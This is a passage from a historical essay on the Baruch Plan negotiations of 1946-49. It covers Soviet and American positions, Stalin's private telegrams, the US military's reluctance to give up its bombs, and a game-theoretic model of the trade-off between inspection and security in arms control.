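The UNAEC adopted the report on 30 December 1946, according to Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. Ten members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Some accounts place this vote in the Security Council, and many chronologies date it to 31 December, the date on the report itself. The Soviet Union lost nothing by abstaining, because the UNAEC decided by majority and a vote against would not have stopped the report. The Soviet Union could still use its veto when the matter reached the Council.

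Kihss was too optimistic when he wrote in the next day's *New York Herald Tribune* that the veto over punishments was the only major disagreement left. Gromyko had said that day that he wanted to correct the American proposals item by item, and he had again asked for an early convention banning the weapons. He also disliked the report's wording on the link to the United Nations, because it did not put control within the framework of the Security Council.

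He did make one important concession, calling it indisputable that control and inspection bodies should work by their own rules and decide by majority "in appropriate cases". Kihss noted that Molotov had already accepted this in the Assembly. The Soviet government was now prepared, at least in words, to give up its veto over the inspectors' daily work, where it could have done the most damage, but nobody had yet settled which cases were appropriate.

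### The proposals of 1947 and the end of the talks

On 14 February 1947, Gromyko told the UN Security Council that the UNAEC's past work was useful, but he attacked the American proposals as one-sided and meant to give one country a monopoly. In March, the Council asked for a second report.

On 11 June 1947 the Soviet Union finally described its own control system, which would still have come after a ban on atomic weapons. Countries would keep their mines and plants. An international commission with its own inspectors would visit them periodically, check their accounts and stocks, and carry out special investigations when it suspected a violation of the ban. The commission could make recommendations to governments and to the Security Council, which would decide on any penalties, subject to the veto.

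This proposal went far beyond the three pages of 1946 and resembled the International Atomic Energy Agency inspections that most countries accepted after 1968 under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But it relied on inspecting national plants, which the Acheson-Lilienthal Report had ruled out as the main safeguard, and the UNAEC majority rejected it as inadequate in the spring of 1948.

In May 1948 the UNAEC's majority recommended that the commission suspend its work. When the UN Security Council debated the recommendation in June, Dmitry Manuilsky, the delegate of Soviet Ukraine, attacked it as an American proposal, and the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution that would have approved the majority's plan. That autumn the Soviet government offered to sign a ban and a control treaty together and bring them into force at the same time, which removed much of the objection to its original demand that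 the ban come first. It still refused international ownership and wanted to keep the veto.

Delegates were also discussing quotas, which would have fixed how much atomic production each country could have. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* summarises a draft directive from November 1948, under which Soviet diplomats were to argue that quotas were useless unless governments first prohibited atomic weapons. The Americans and British thought quotas could be useful without that condition. This suggests that the offer of simultaneous treaties had not made Moscow much more flexible about anything short of a ban.

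On 29 July 1949, the UNAEC's chairman wrote to the Security Council about the impasse. The Council had his letter on its agenda for 16 September, eighteen days after the first Soviet test and a week before Truman announced the test. The General Assembly replaced the UNAEC with a disarmament commission in January 1952.

### What the American plan looked like from Moscow

The balance of votes alone gave Soviet leaders a reason to distrust the Authority. Ten of the UNAEC's twelve members had backed Baruch's plan, and the other two, both in the Soviet bloc, had abstained. An Authority with a similar membership would have decided where to build plants, which reactors to license and how much fuel each country could lease. Gromyko had little reason to expect it to treat the Soviet Union fairly in a dispute with the United States.

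The Soviet Union also objected to foreign management. In the UN Security Council in 1948, Gromyko described the Authority as a kind of international trust in which American financial and industrial monopolies would give the orders. This was a caricature, since the consultants had wanted an international staff and public ownership. But nearly everyone who knew how to run a separation plant or a large pile in 1946 was American, British or Canadian, so the Authority would have had to recruit most of its early experts from those countries. Officials who planned the whole Soviet economy from Moscow would have had to let an Authority that relied on these foreigners own part of it, at a time when many people expected atomic power to become a major source of electricity.

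Inspection would also have exposed military secrets. The Authority's geologists would almost certainly have seen railways, factories and airfields while surveying the country. American war planners were short of this information and relied heavily on captured German photographs. Inspection would therefore have helped the United States, which already had atomic bombs, choose targets in the Soviet Union. Any inspection of a weaker rival raises this problem. Soviet officials also guarded ordinary economic information closely. On 9 June 1947, two days before they offered inspection at the United Nations, they issued a decree that set long terms in labour camps for disclosing state secrets.

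The most important of those secrets was the bomb programme. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin's government set up a Special Committee to build a bomb as fast as possible. Lavrenty Beria, who had run the secret police, chaired it. The Soviet delegation to the UNAEC seems to have taken instructions from this committee as well as from the foreign ministry, so some of the people advising on atomic control were also in charge of making the bomb. The programme's first experimental reactor began working in Moscow on 25 December 1946, five days before the UNAEC's vote.

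Baruch's terms cannot have caused the Soviet decision to build a bomb, because Stalin made that decision when the committee was created, ten months before Baruch spoke. The terms could only have affected whether he would later stop the project.

The Soviet atomic programme also reduced what the American plan could offer Stalin. Some of the Authority's plants would probably have stood on Soviet territory, where the Soviet Union could have seized them if the system collapsed. This might have appealed to a country with no programme of its own, but Stalin already expected to have such plants without foreign managers.

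### What Stalin and Molotov wrote to each other

In 2020 the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, published documents from Stalin's personal papers that the historian Sergey Radchenko had obtained from a Moscow archive. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, explained them in the center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Most date from the last three months of 1946, when Molotov was leading the Soviet delegation at the UN General Assembly and Stalin was sending telegrams from Sochi under the name "Druzhkov".

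The Soviet position began to change when Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation to the UNAEC, wrote to Molotov and Beria on 12 October 1946. He complained that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and asked for a more active approach. He told them the Soviet position was weak because the Soviet Union appeared to oppose the whole idea of verification and control.

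Just over two weeks later, Stalin answered 31 written questions from Hugh Baillie, the president of the United Press news agency. Baillie (1946) reported in *Stalin responds to United Press questions, says Churchill greatest threat to peace* that foreign ministries around the world were studying the replies closely. In one reply, Stalin said that strict international control was necessary. Holloway's Wilson Center essay suggests that Skobeltsyn's letter probably prompted this statement.

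In the Assembly the next day, 29 October, Molotov called for a general reduction of armaments, starting with a ban on atomic weapons. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled the text home. Molotov also attacked the Baruch Plan as a way of preserving the American monopoly, and warned that other countries might soon have atomic bombs "and perhaps something else". None of the four points in his proposal dealt with control, although Stalin had just endorsed control in public.

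On 7 November, Molotov told Stalin in *Cable No. 198* (1946) that the American delegate and press were "bombarding" the Soviet proposals for not mentioning international control. He suggested adding a fifth point, which would create permanent control within the Security Council system, with special inspection bodies.

Stalin agreed two days later, asking for only one change to the fifth point (Stalin, 1946, *Stalin telegram to Molotov*). He wrote that control of the ban on atomic weapons "may and should be permanent", but that control of general arms reduction should end once countries had reduced their forces, because it would then be unnecessary and "not favourable for us". In the same telegram, he told Molotov to stress in speeches that the Soviet Union had never misused its veto.

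Molotov sent Stalin the finished wording on 26 November in *Cable Nos. 423-424* (1946), and Stalin replied, "I agree". According to the archive's summary of the cable, Soviet diplomats were not to draw attention to the fact that control of arms reduction would be temporary. When the Americans offered their own disarmament resolution in early December, Stalin accepted it as a basis for discussion but insisted on particular wording. He advised against further additions, which he expected to fail. The Assembly's unanimous resolution of 14 December contained most of the wording that Molotov wanted.

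### Movement towards inspection, or better propaganda?

The best evidence that Stalin was moving towards real inspection is his reply of 9 November. He was telegraphing his own foreign minister in secret and had no need to impress anyone. In one paragraph he rejected a kind of control that would hurt Soviet interests, but raised no such objection to permanent inspection of atomic energy. The public concessions that followed are consistent with the telegram. Gromyko accepted majority votes in the control bodies in December, and his government proposed an inspection system the next June.

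There is, however, a less hopeful explanation of why Stalin treated the two kinds of control differently. Inspecting armies would have exposed the Soviet Union's largest military advantage. Inspecting atomic weapons after a ban would at first have mainly constrained the United States, the only country with bombs. The inspectors would also have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union could veto sanctions. Stalin could therefore have approved permanent atomic control in private without intending to let inspectors near his own programme.

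The reasons that Soviet officials gave one another also favour the less hopeful reading. Skobeltsyn worried about how the Soviet position appeared, Molotov about attacks in the press, and Stalin about what to say in speeches. None of the published telegrams discusses which Soviet sites inspectors might visit or what would happen to the bomb programme if the Americans accepted. Molotov and Stalin would probably have raised these questions if they had been preparing to open the country's most secret factories to foreigners.

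Holloway reaches a similar conclusion in the Wilson Center essay. He writes that Stalin and Molotov paid careful attention to the Soviet position, but this does not mean they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly, so it made sense for him to criticise the Baruch Plan and offer an alternative that was as coherent as possible.

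This seems the better reading of the autumn of 1946, but it proves less than it might appear to. Governments sometimes adopt a position for show and then find it hard to abandon. If the United States had accepted the fifth point and asked for details, Stalin would have had to supply them or be seen to retreat. The continuing Soviet bomb programme does not show that the offers were insincere. The United States was also making bombs while it negotiated, and even a Soviet leader who wanted international control would have been reckless to stop work before it was in place.

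Internal planning documents would be better evidence of whether Stalin took inspection seriously or offered it as propaganda. If he was serious, officials should have planned for inspection, for example by listing the plants that the Soviet Union would declare or by asking Beria's committee how its work would change. The delegation might also have had secret instructions on what to concede if the Americans gave way on the bombs. If the offers were propaganda, the files should contain advice on publicity but no such plans or instructions. The published telegrams fit the propaganda reading, but they are mostly about drafting resolutions in New York and would be unlikely to include plans for Soviet factories in either case.

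The published set also has large gaps. It has no papers from the weeks in June 1946 when Soviet officials prepared Gromyko's draft, and none on the internal decisions behind the proposals of June 1947, which went furthest towards inspection. On 20 November 1946 Vladimir Dekanozov, a deputy foreign minister, told Stalin that Ambassador Smith had spoken of Truman's interest in atomic control and wanted a meeting. The set has no record of how Stalin reacted to this chance to explore a bargain away from the press.

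Some forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, according to a book by his son that Holloway quotes in the Wilson Center essay. Gromyko's opinion deserves considerable weight because he had negotiated for Stalin and knew the Soviet system from within. But he was recalling events long past, and at the time he was a young diplomat in New York while Stalin and Beria made the decisions in Moscow.

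Gromyko also said that Stalin refused because he "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". This leaves open whether Stalin would have wanted a bomb even if the Americans had none. His programme, his secrecy and his suspicion of foreigners all suggest that he would. But if Gromyko remembered the reasoning correctly, Stalin refused partly because of a belief about the United States, and nothing Baruch offered in 1946 gave him much reason to change that belief.

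## Would the United States have given up its atomic bombs?

Gromyko recalled that Stalin was sure Truman would not give up atomic weapons. Truman's government had publicly offered to give them up on certain conditions, but its officials never agreed on what would satisfy those conditions. Several senior military advisers wanted the United States to keep its bombs for many years or permanently.

### What Baruch was allowed to promise

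Truman sent Baruch written instructions on 7 June 1946, a week before the speech, according to the State Department's *United States policy at the United Nations*. When a reporter asked on 20 June whether Baruch had orders to use the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, Truman replied that Baruch had stated American policy "at the direction of the President" (Truman Library transcript, 1946). He was more guarded in a letter to Baruch on 10 July, writing that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure the rest of the world could not arm against it.

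Truman may only have been restating the plan, under which other countries would have had no plants of their own where they could make bombs. But if he wanted complete certainty, no system of control could have provided it, as he had admitted in the declaration of November 1945.

Ten weeks after the speech, Baruch's delegation met the American members of the UN's Military Staff Committee, through which the permanent members' armed forces advised the Security Council. Groves also attended. According to the State Department's *Notes of a Meeting Between the United States Delegation* (1946), Admiral Turner reminded the others that the United States had made "no definite commitment to destroy our stocks" and had proposed only to dispose of them at a late stage, under the terms of a treaty. He thought it might be dangerous that the public believed otherwise. He wanted a final opinion from the Joint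 Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, before anyone made a firmer promise.

Hancock admitted that the delegation's thinking "had not completely jelled" on whether any bombs should exist anywhere. General Kenney wanted the United States to hold a stockpile in trust for the Security Council. General Lemnitzer worried that if no international body had bombs, a government that secretly built some would gain more from using them. One of Baruch's staff replied that a world without bombs would have longer warning of an attack. Ferdinand Eberstadt, another banker advising Baruch, suggested that the United States hold the bombs first, that a United Nations force hold them later, and that they eventually be destroyed. The participants did not choose between these ideas at the meeting.

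Groves estimated that the Baruch Plan's stages would take at least five years, even if they overlapped. If a treaty had come into force in 1947 and the United States had disposed of its bombs at the end of the stages, it would have kept them until at least 1952.

The group also discussed who would decide that the time had come. General Ridgway wanted every nation to have proved its good faith at every stage. Hancock pointed out that the United States could not be the only judge, and that a treaty would have to specify the conditions and who would certify them. Kenney proposed the Military Staff Committee, which would have "the merit of retaining the veto", and Eberstadt called this a very good suggestion. Baruch had told the United Nations in June that no veto should protect a violator, but now two of his advisers liked the idea of a veto over American disarmament. The Soviet Union would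 have had the same veto, but using it on this question would only have left the bombs in American hands.

### The advice of the Joint Chiefs

The Joint Chiefs of Staff had considered the problem in January 1946, after consulting Groves. They reasoned that the United States could hardly forbid other countries to build bombs unless it destroyed its own or the others accepted it as trustee of the only stockpile. They rejected the first option outright, writing that the United States "should not destroy its bombs". They considered the second worth exploring but thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept it. This left no arrangement that both the Joint Chiefs and Stalin were likely to support.

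Yet the Joint Chiefs urged the government to lead the effort for international control. They believed that American industry, concentrated in a few regions, was especially vulnerable to atomic attack, and that without control there would certainly be an arms race. Since the American lead would shrink, they wanted action before other countries had bombs. But they did not trust inspection, and warned that even a 99 per cent effective system would be no guarantee. It is hard to see what agreement would have persuaded them to reverse their advice about the stockpile.

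Baruch asked seven senior commanders for their views in May. Admiral Leahy, in *The Chief of Staff to the Commander in Chief*, advised him to seek a treaty that outlawed the use of atomic bombs except in retaliation authorised by a majority of the Security Council, which would have required somebody to keep bombs. Leahy also wanted no limit on American production until inspection had been tested and the Allies had ratified peace treaties with their former enemies. Most of the Allies, but not the Soviet Union, signed a peace treaty with Japan in 1951, and the four occupying powers did not sign a final settlement with Germany until 1990.

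General Eisenhower, the army's chief of staff, took the prevention of atomic war more seriously than some of his colleagues. According to Schnabel's *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1945-1947* (1996), he wanted the services to show that they were as eager to prevent such a war as to win one. His staff thought the United States needed either a "hard-boiled and enforceable world agreement" or, with its allies, exclusive supremacy in atomic weapons. Supremacy would have meant destroying, where necessary, other countries' ability to build bombs. The staff thought the United States was then in the best position to obtain an agreement and that in five years it would be too late.

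On 9 December, while the General Assembly was debating disarmament, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1946) advised that the United States should accept a disarmament proposal only if it applied to every member of the United Nations and every member accepted it. Taken literally, this condition would have let any small country block the whole agreement.

Truman did not have to follow any of this advice. But senators would have called the same officers to testify on a treaty, and he would have found it hard to win approval over the officers' objections.

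### Soldiers and bombs

According to the Department of Energy, American officials saw Soviet troops in Europe as a threat because the United States was demobilising so quickly, and they would not surrender the atomic deterrent without adequate controls. The American armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in mid-1945 to about 3 million a year later and 1.6 million by mid-1947. In May 1946 Time magazine reported that officials in Washington believed the bomb was one restraint on Soviet power politics.

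In the Joint Chiefs' official history, Schnabel repeats the view of the time that the Soviet Union kept its forces almost at wartime strength, which was an exaggeration. By figures the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave in 1960, Soviet forces fell from about 11.4 million in 1945 to 2.9 million in 1948. Western planners often credited Stalin with 175 divisions, but many were far below full strength. The Soviet Union still had many more soldiers within reach of western Europe than the Americans and British did. Eliminating all atomic bombs would have deprived the United States of its main answer to that army, while the Soviet Union had no bombs yet to give up.

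The American stockpile was much smaller than most people supposed. The government kept the numbers secret for decades, and the figures now usually given are these:

| Year | American atomic bombs |
|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | about 170 |

Counts vary slightly with the month and the definition of a complete weapon. The early bombs were sets of components that trained teams would have had to assemble before a mission. In February 1947, according to Schnabel, the Joint Chiefs warned that even if all the fissile material produced that year went into bombs, the supply would fall far short of military needs. Truman was visibly shocked when the new Atomic Energy Commission told him on 3 April that the supply was "very small", that none of the bombs was assembled, and that the assembly teams had not finished training.

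Truman probably did not know during the 1946 talks how few bombs he had to give up. The shortage did not make his government more willing to give them up, because his advisers concluded that the country needed more. The United States had nine bombs in 1946, but it also had the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford and the people who ran them, so it could produce more. It would have had to hand the plants to the Authority as well.

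### How long would the monopoly last?

The longer officials expected the monopoly to last, the less reason they had to trade it away. Groves gave some of the longest estimates. In 1945 he told officials that the Soviet Union might need as many as twenty years to build a bomb. In their January paper, the Joint Chiefs estimated that any great power would need five to seven years if more advanced countries helped it obtain specialised equipment, and fifteen to twenty if they did not. By March, according to Schnabel, they had settled on a technological lead of five to ten years. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had directed much of the government's wartime science and later sat on Acheson's committee, had expected the lead to last no more than three or four years, according to *The Manhattan Project*. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima.

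Groves based his confidence partly on uranium. In 1944 the American and British governments had set up a joint agency, the Combined Development Trust, to buy ore around the world, above all from the rich Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo. Groves, who chaired it, reported at the end of 1945 that it controlled about 97 per cent of the uranium coming from the countries then producing it. In early 1947, while the control plan was still under discussion, the Joint Chiefs' strategic planners argued that as much of the world's available ore as possible should go to the United States, at least until other countries accepted the plan and the American stockpile was large enough.

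This strategy could have worked only if the Soviet Union had depended on high-grade ore from abroad. Groves himself told Baruch's delegation in August 1946 that uranium was so valuable to national security that governments would search everywhere for it and learn to work low-grade deposits. The Soviet Union did this in Central Asia and also took over mines in Czechoslovakia and eastern Germany. Soviet troops had captured about 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany in 1945, and one of the Soviet bomb's designers later said this saved the programme about a year.

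Spies also saved the Soviet Union time. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed on the design of the American plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists copied it for their first test. But the Soviets still had to build their own factories, so espionage explains only part of the error in the longer American estimates. Groves and others had also underestimated Soviet industry and how much Stalin would spend on the bomb. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the test, the Central Intelligence Agency was still giving mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

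Bush and Conant expected a short monopoly and pressed early for international control, while Groves expected a long one and was in no hurry. This suggests that the estimates affected policy, although views on policy may also have affected the estimates, since a long estimate suited anyone who already distrusted the Soviet Union. When Truman learned in September 1949 that the monopoly had ended, his government was not carrying out any stage of an agreement that it could have sped up.

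### Spies, senators and voters

In September 1945, Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with papers that revealed a spy ring. The story became public in February 1946, while Acheson's consultants were writing their report. Those exposed included Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the atomic project in Canada and given Soviet agents information and small samples of uranium. A British court sentenced him to ten years in prison in May, six weeks before Baruch's speech.

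The historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue that after this publicity it would have been "political suicide" for Truman to support any scheme that gave up the monopoly and relied on trusting Moscow, according to a 2009 Times Higher Education review of their book, *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*. This seems too strong if it means that Truman could not make any offer, because his government published the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and presented Baruch's plan after the news broke. But neither plan asked Americans to rely on Soviet promises first. The main effect of the spy case was probably to rule out an early American concession, such as a halt in bomb production, that might have tested Soviet intentions.

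The spy scandal also affected the atomic energy bill that Senator Brien McMahon was drafting. In February Truman had asked McMahon to make sure that the new American commission could carry out any international agreement at once. After the scandal, senators tightened the bill's secrecy rules. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August, set penalties up to death for passing secrets with intent to harm the country. It also banned exchanges of information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The ban applied even to Britain, which had helped to build the bomb.

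The Act allowed for international control by stating that a later treaty would override any conflicting provision, roughly as Truman had requested. But Congress kept the decision for itself, and a treaty needed the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. In a full Senate of 96, any 33 could have defeated it. The Senate had rejected the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War, and politicians of Truman's generation remembered that well.

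Baruch told the August meeting that Tom Connally and Arthur Vandenberg, the Senate's leading Democrat and Republican on foreign affairs, were "most emphatic" about stages. Vandenberg had already objected that the UN resolution creating the UNAEC was unclear about them, and Byrnes had publicly clarified the point to satisfy him. In November the Republicans won control of both houses of Congress. Vandenberg supported Baruch's plan, so he would have been a powerful Republican ally for a treaty with long stages and firm inspection, but he would have been much harder to persuade to accept one that gave up the bombs early.

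Public opinion gave senators little reason to support international control. In a Gallup poll in late August 1945, about seven in ten Americans wanted their country to keep the secret of the bomb, and about one in seven wanted the UN Security Council to control it. Respondents had known of the bomb for less than a month and had no plan with safeguards to consider, so we cannot tell from their answers how Americans would have judged a treaty that the Soviet Union had signed and Vandenberg had endorsed.

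### Bikini and the dismissal of Wallace

While the UNAEC was meeting, the United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The first, on 1 July 1946, sank five of the target ships. The second, an underwater explosion on 25 July, came within a day of Gromyko rejecting the American plan. Soviet critics accused the United States of wanting to perfect the bomb rather than restrict it.

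Some Americans had raised the same objection. Schnabel reports that Senator Scott Lucas asked in January why the country was planning to display atomic power if it meant to outlaw the bomb, and that Lucas later joined another senator in trying to have the tests cancelled. But the tests were not designed as a threat to accompany Baruch's speech. Truman had approved them on 10 January, two weeks before the UNAEC existed. In August 1945 McMahon had already suggested bombing captured Japanese ships, and the navy wanted to know what atomic weapons would do to a fleet.

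Truman could still have postponed the atomic tests while the delegates talked. He had already delayed the first one until July, but when a reporter asked whether he might delay it indefinitely, he said it would happen on 1 July "if I remain President until that day". The two tests used up a large part of the small American stockpile. His decision to go ahead suggests that he saw no conflict between offering to give up the bomb and learning to use it better. Soviet officials could reasonably have taken the tests as a sign that he expected to keep the weapon.

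Henry Wallace was the strongest critic of the atomic plan within Truman's cabinet. His July letter to Truman, which objected to the stages in the American plan among other things, appeared in the newspapers in mid-September, just after he had criticised Byrnes's Soviet policy in a speech. In *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt* (1946), Baruch complained that what Wallace had written about the bomb was "not based on fact" and wanted him to say that he had been misinformed. On 18 September, after a long meeting with Truman, Wallace promised to make no more public speeches until the Paris peace conference ended, and told reporters he was staying in the cabinet (Papers Past's *Mr Wallace Decides To Keep Silence*).

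Two days later Truman asked him to resign. In *The President's News Conference on Foreign Policy*, Truman (1946) explained that the government "must stand as a unit" in its relations with the world. The quarrel was about policy toward the Soviet Union as a whole, so the dismissal is weak evidence of whether Truman wanted international control. But it removed the cabinet member most likely to argue for changing the American terms, and it showed others the risk of doing so in public.

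### An offer or a trap?

Some private remarks by American officials support the suspicion that they were preparing to blame Moscow. Groves told the August meeting that the delegation must show the world it had given Russia every chance to understand and accept the plan. He thought this essential whether or not the Russians were likely to accept, because if they refused, the world, and especially American scientists, would support whatever the United States did next. Hancock said he had carefully avoided the word "compromise" in answering Gromyko. He did not want to confirm the charge that the plan was take-it-or-leave-it, but he also had "no intention whatever" of compromising on its basic principles.

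In October Franklin Lindsay, one of Baruch's aides, had a rare private conversation with the Soviet diplomat Arkady Sobolev. According to the Department of Energy, Sobolev told him that the Soviet government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference. Lindsay concluded that a halt in American bomb production would do nothing to make the Soviet Union accept inspection. He may well have been right, but he based this broad conclusion on one conversation, and the United States never tested it by halting production.

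In his *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, Truman called the ten UNAEC votes in favour "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal". But the Soviet Union, whose agreement mattered most, was one of the two states that had abstained.

None of this proves that the offer was a trap. A sincere government that expected a refusal would also have wanted to look reasonable. In the private meeting where Groves talked about world support, Eberstadt argued against keeping an American stockpile because other nations would not accept it and because having no bombs was closer to the aims of the United Nations. Turner was willing to open every American industrial plant to international inspectors if other countries did the same. Neither man would have had much reason to say this if everyone in the room had regarded the plan as propaganda.

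Truman disliked the atomic bomb. On 10 August 1945 he told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing because the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. In 1948 he refused to give the military custody of the bombs, telling officials that a weapon that wiped out women and children was not an ordinary military one. But in April 1947 he had approved the production of more bombs. It seems he hated the idea of using them but was not ready to give them up.

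Zaidi and Dafoe, who are otherwise sceptical about American motives, stress how unusual it was that influential people in a state with a nuclear monopoly seriously considered giving it up. Acheson, Lilienthal and Oppenheimer had worked out in detail how the United States would do so. Making the offer insincerely would also have been risky, because if Stalin had accepted, Truman would have had to send a treaty to the Senate or publicly break his word.

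The United States would probably have carried out the early stages of such a treaty, because it would have gained a survey of Soviet uranium while keeping its bombs. A later president and Senate would have decided in the 1950s whether to give them up, advised by a military that had opposed doing so from the start. Several years of Soviet openness might have changed their minds, because most American objections rested on distrust. But if they had refused, the Soviet Union would already have revealed its mines and handed over its plants, and the United States would still have had its bombs.

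## Could any agreement have been safe for both sides?

Even if Truman and Stalin had both wanted international control, the move from one country having atomic bombs to none having them would have taken years, and either government might have backed out along the way. An agreement would have been safe only if it left neither side badly exposed if the other withdrew.

### The order of the steps

The consultants saw this difficulty and left it to the negotiators. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report (formally the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, 1946) says that the timing of American concessions might decide whether other countries accepted the plan, but would not affect whether it worked once it was running. The consultants fixed only the starting point, control of uranium and thorium. In its letter introducing the report, Acheson's committee foresaw at least four points at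 which the United States would disclose information. Baruch then made the surrender of the bombs the last step.

Nobody agreed on a full timetable. According to Wu, the UNAEC's discussion of the transition was inconclusive, so parts of the table are inferred. The Soviet half combines Gromyko's June 1946 draft with the inspection system his government described a year later.

| Step | What the United States has given up | What the Soviet Union has given up | If the deal collapses here |
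|---|---|---|---|
| **American order** | | | |
| Talks in the UNAEC | Some secret theory | Nothing | The United States keeps its bombs, plants and skilled staff. The Soviet Union has learned a little that might help its own programme |
| The Authority surveys and takes control of uranium and thorium | Its knowledge of raw materials, and control of its own ore | The location and size of its deposits, control of its ore, and whatever else the surveyors see | The United States has its bombs and is still making more. The Soviet Union has lost much of its secrecy and perhaps some of its ore |
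| The Authority takes over existing plants and builds others abroad | Ownership of Oak Ridge and Hanford, and the knowledge of how to run them | Any plants of its own | The United States has its bombs and can retake its plants at once. The Soviet Union can seize plants on its territory, but needs a year or more to make a useful number of bombs |
| The United States stops making bombs and disposes of them | Its bombs, and later its knowledge of bomb design | Nothing more | Neither side has bombs and both can seize plants. The Americans have more experience, and the Soviet Union has the larger army in Europe |
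| **Soviet order** | | | |
| The ban takes effect, and countries destroy their bombs within three months | All its bombs | A promise not to make any | The United States has no bombs but can soon make more. The secret Soviet programme is intact |
| Inspectors begin visiting mines and plants | Secrecy about the sites it declares | Secrecy about the sites it declares | Both keep their plants. The United States can rearm first, unless the Soviet Union has hidden some bombs |

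If the steps are taken in the American order, the Soviet Union is worse off than the United States after every step but the last. To reassure Americans, the consultants wrote that a breakdown at any time during the transition would leave the United States "in a favorable position". *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, focused on the same imbalance in its first detailed attack on Baruch's plan. Zaidi and Dafoe report that it asked why the United States could keep making bombs during most of the process.

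The Soviet sequence of steps would have been less dangerous for the United States than Baruch's supporters feared, at least at first. Gromyko's draft let the United States keep Oak Ridge and Hanford, so it could have replaced its few bombs much faster than the Soviet Union could have built its first. But the danger would have grown with each year that passed without inspections, because the Soviet Union could eventually have built a bomb in secret while the United States had none.

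Negotiators could have mixed the two orders. For example, the United States might have stopped making bombs on the day the ore survey began and destroyed some of its stock as each region was finished. This would have been fairer, but the United States could have undone these concessions more easily. It could have restarted its factories and rebuilt its bombs, while the Soviet Union could not have made the locations of its mines secret again. Disclosures of American science would also have been permanent, but the consultants thought these would shorten a rival's work by perhaps a year, and possibly by no significant amount.

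### Wallace's two cards

Henry Wallace made this complaint in his July letter to Truman. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only "two cards" to play: the Americans did not know how far its atomic research had got or how much uranium and thorium it had. The United States held a stockpile of bombs, working plants, long-range bombers and bases across half the globe. Wallace objected, in the passage that Zaidi and Dafoe quote, that Washington wanted to see both cards immediately and would then decide whether to go on with the game.

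Wallace exaggerated the freedom the United States would have had. Baruch wanted the charter to fix the stages, or at least the way of moving between them, so an American government that stopped after the survey might have been breaking a treaty. But Wallace was right about enforcement, because the Soviet Union could not have forced a later Congress to give up the bombs.

Wallace wanted a single treaty that would commit both countries at the start to a definite sequence of steps. According to *Wallace Again*, a press report of September 1946, he favoured seeking an accord even though the Soviet Union might prefer to stall until it had caught up. He reasoned that the United States had far more to bargain with. According to the notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*, Baruch attacked Wallace's account of the plan at a press conference on 2 October, and Wallace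 answered that Baruch's "stern and inflexible" attitude had created the impasse. In this exchange, neither man explained how a written sequence would protect a country that had already disclosed its secrets.

### The transparency-security trade-off

Wallace was describing a problem that affects most attempts to limit weapons. Inspectors looking for forbidden weapons may also learn where to bomb a country, how weak its army is or how to overthrow its government. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) calls this the transparency-security trade-off and uses a mathematical model to work out when it rules out a deal.

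In the model, one state might arm and another watches it. The watching state can attack or build more weapons of its own, or it can offer the other a reward for not arming. The state that might arm decides whether to let inspectors in. If it cheats, it pays a cost and has some chance of obtaining the new weapon in each period. In slightly simplified notation, cheating does not pay if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

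λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that the watching state notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides save by having a deal, which is the most the watching state could offer as a reward. G is how much better off the cheating state would be with the new weapon than if it were caught and punished, k is the cost of trying, and δ reduces the value of anything that comes later. The left side is what the cheating state expects to lose, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

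Suppose, using invented numbers and ignoring δ, that S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. If an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, the watching state must notice one failed attempt in three. If the chance of success rises to 20 per cent, it must notice almost nine in ten, so a country with better engineers needs closer watching. If G then falls to 30 while the chance of success stays at 20 per cent, noticing fewer than four in ten is enough. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a hidden weapon matters less when a country already has a hundred.

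The inspected state has to worry about what the other side will do with the information. The more inspectors see, the more the watching state could gain from an attack or an arms race, and beyond some level of inspection it would do better to use what it had learned than to keep the deal. If spies and other unilateral means are not good enough, a deal is possible only when

lowest level of inspection that deters cheating ≤ highest level that is safe for the inspected state

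In the model, if inspection could reveal cheating and nothing else, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state would risk nothing by signing, because it would see any violation at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal. The model therefore implies that mistrust alone does not prevent arms control, since enough inspection can replace trust.

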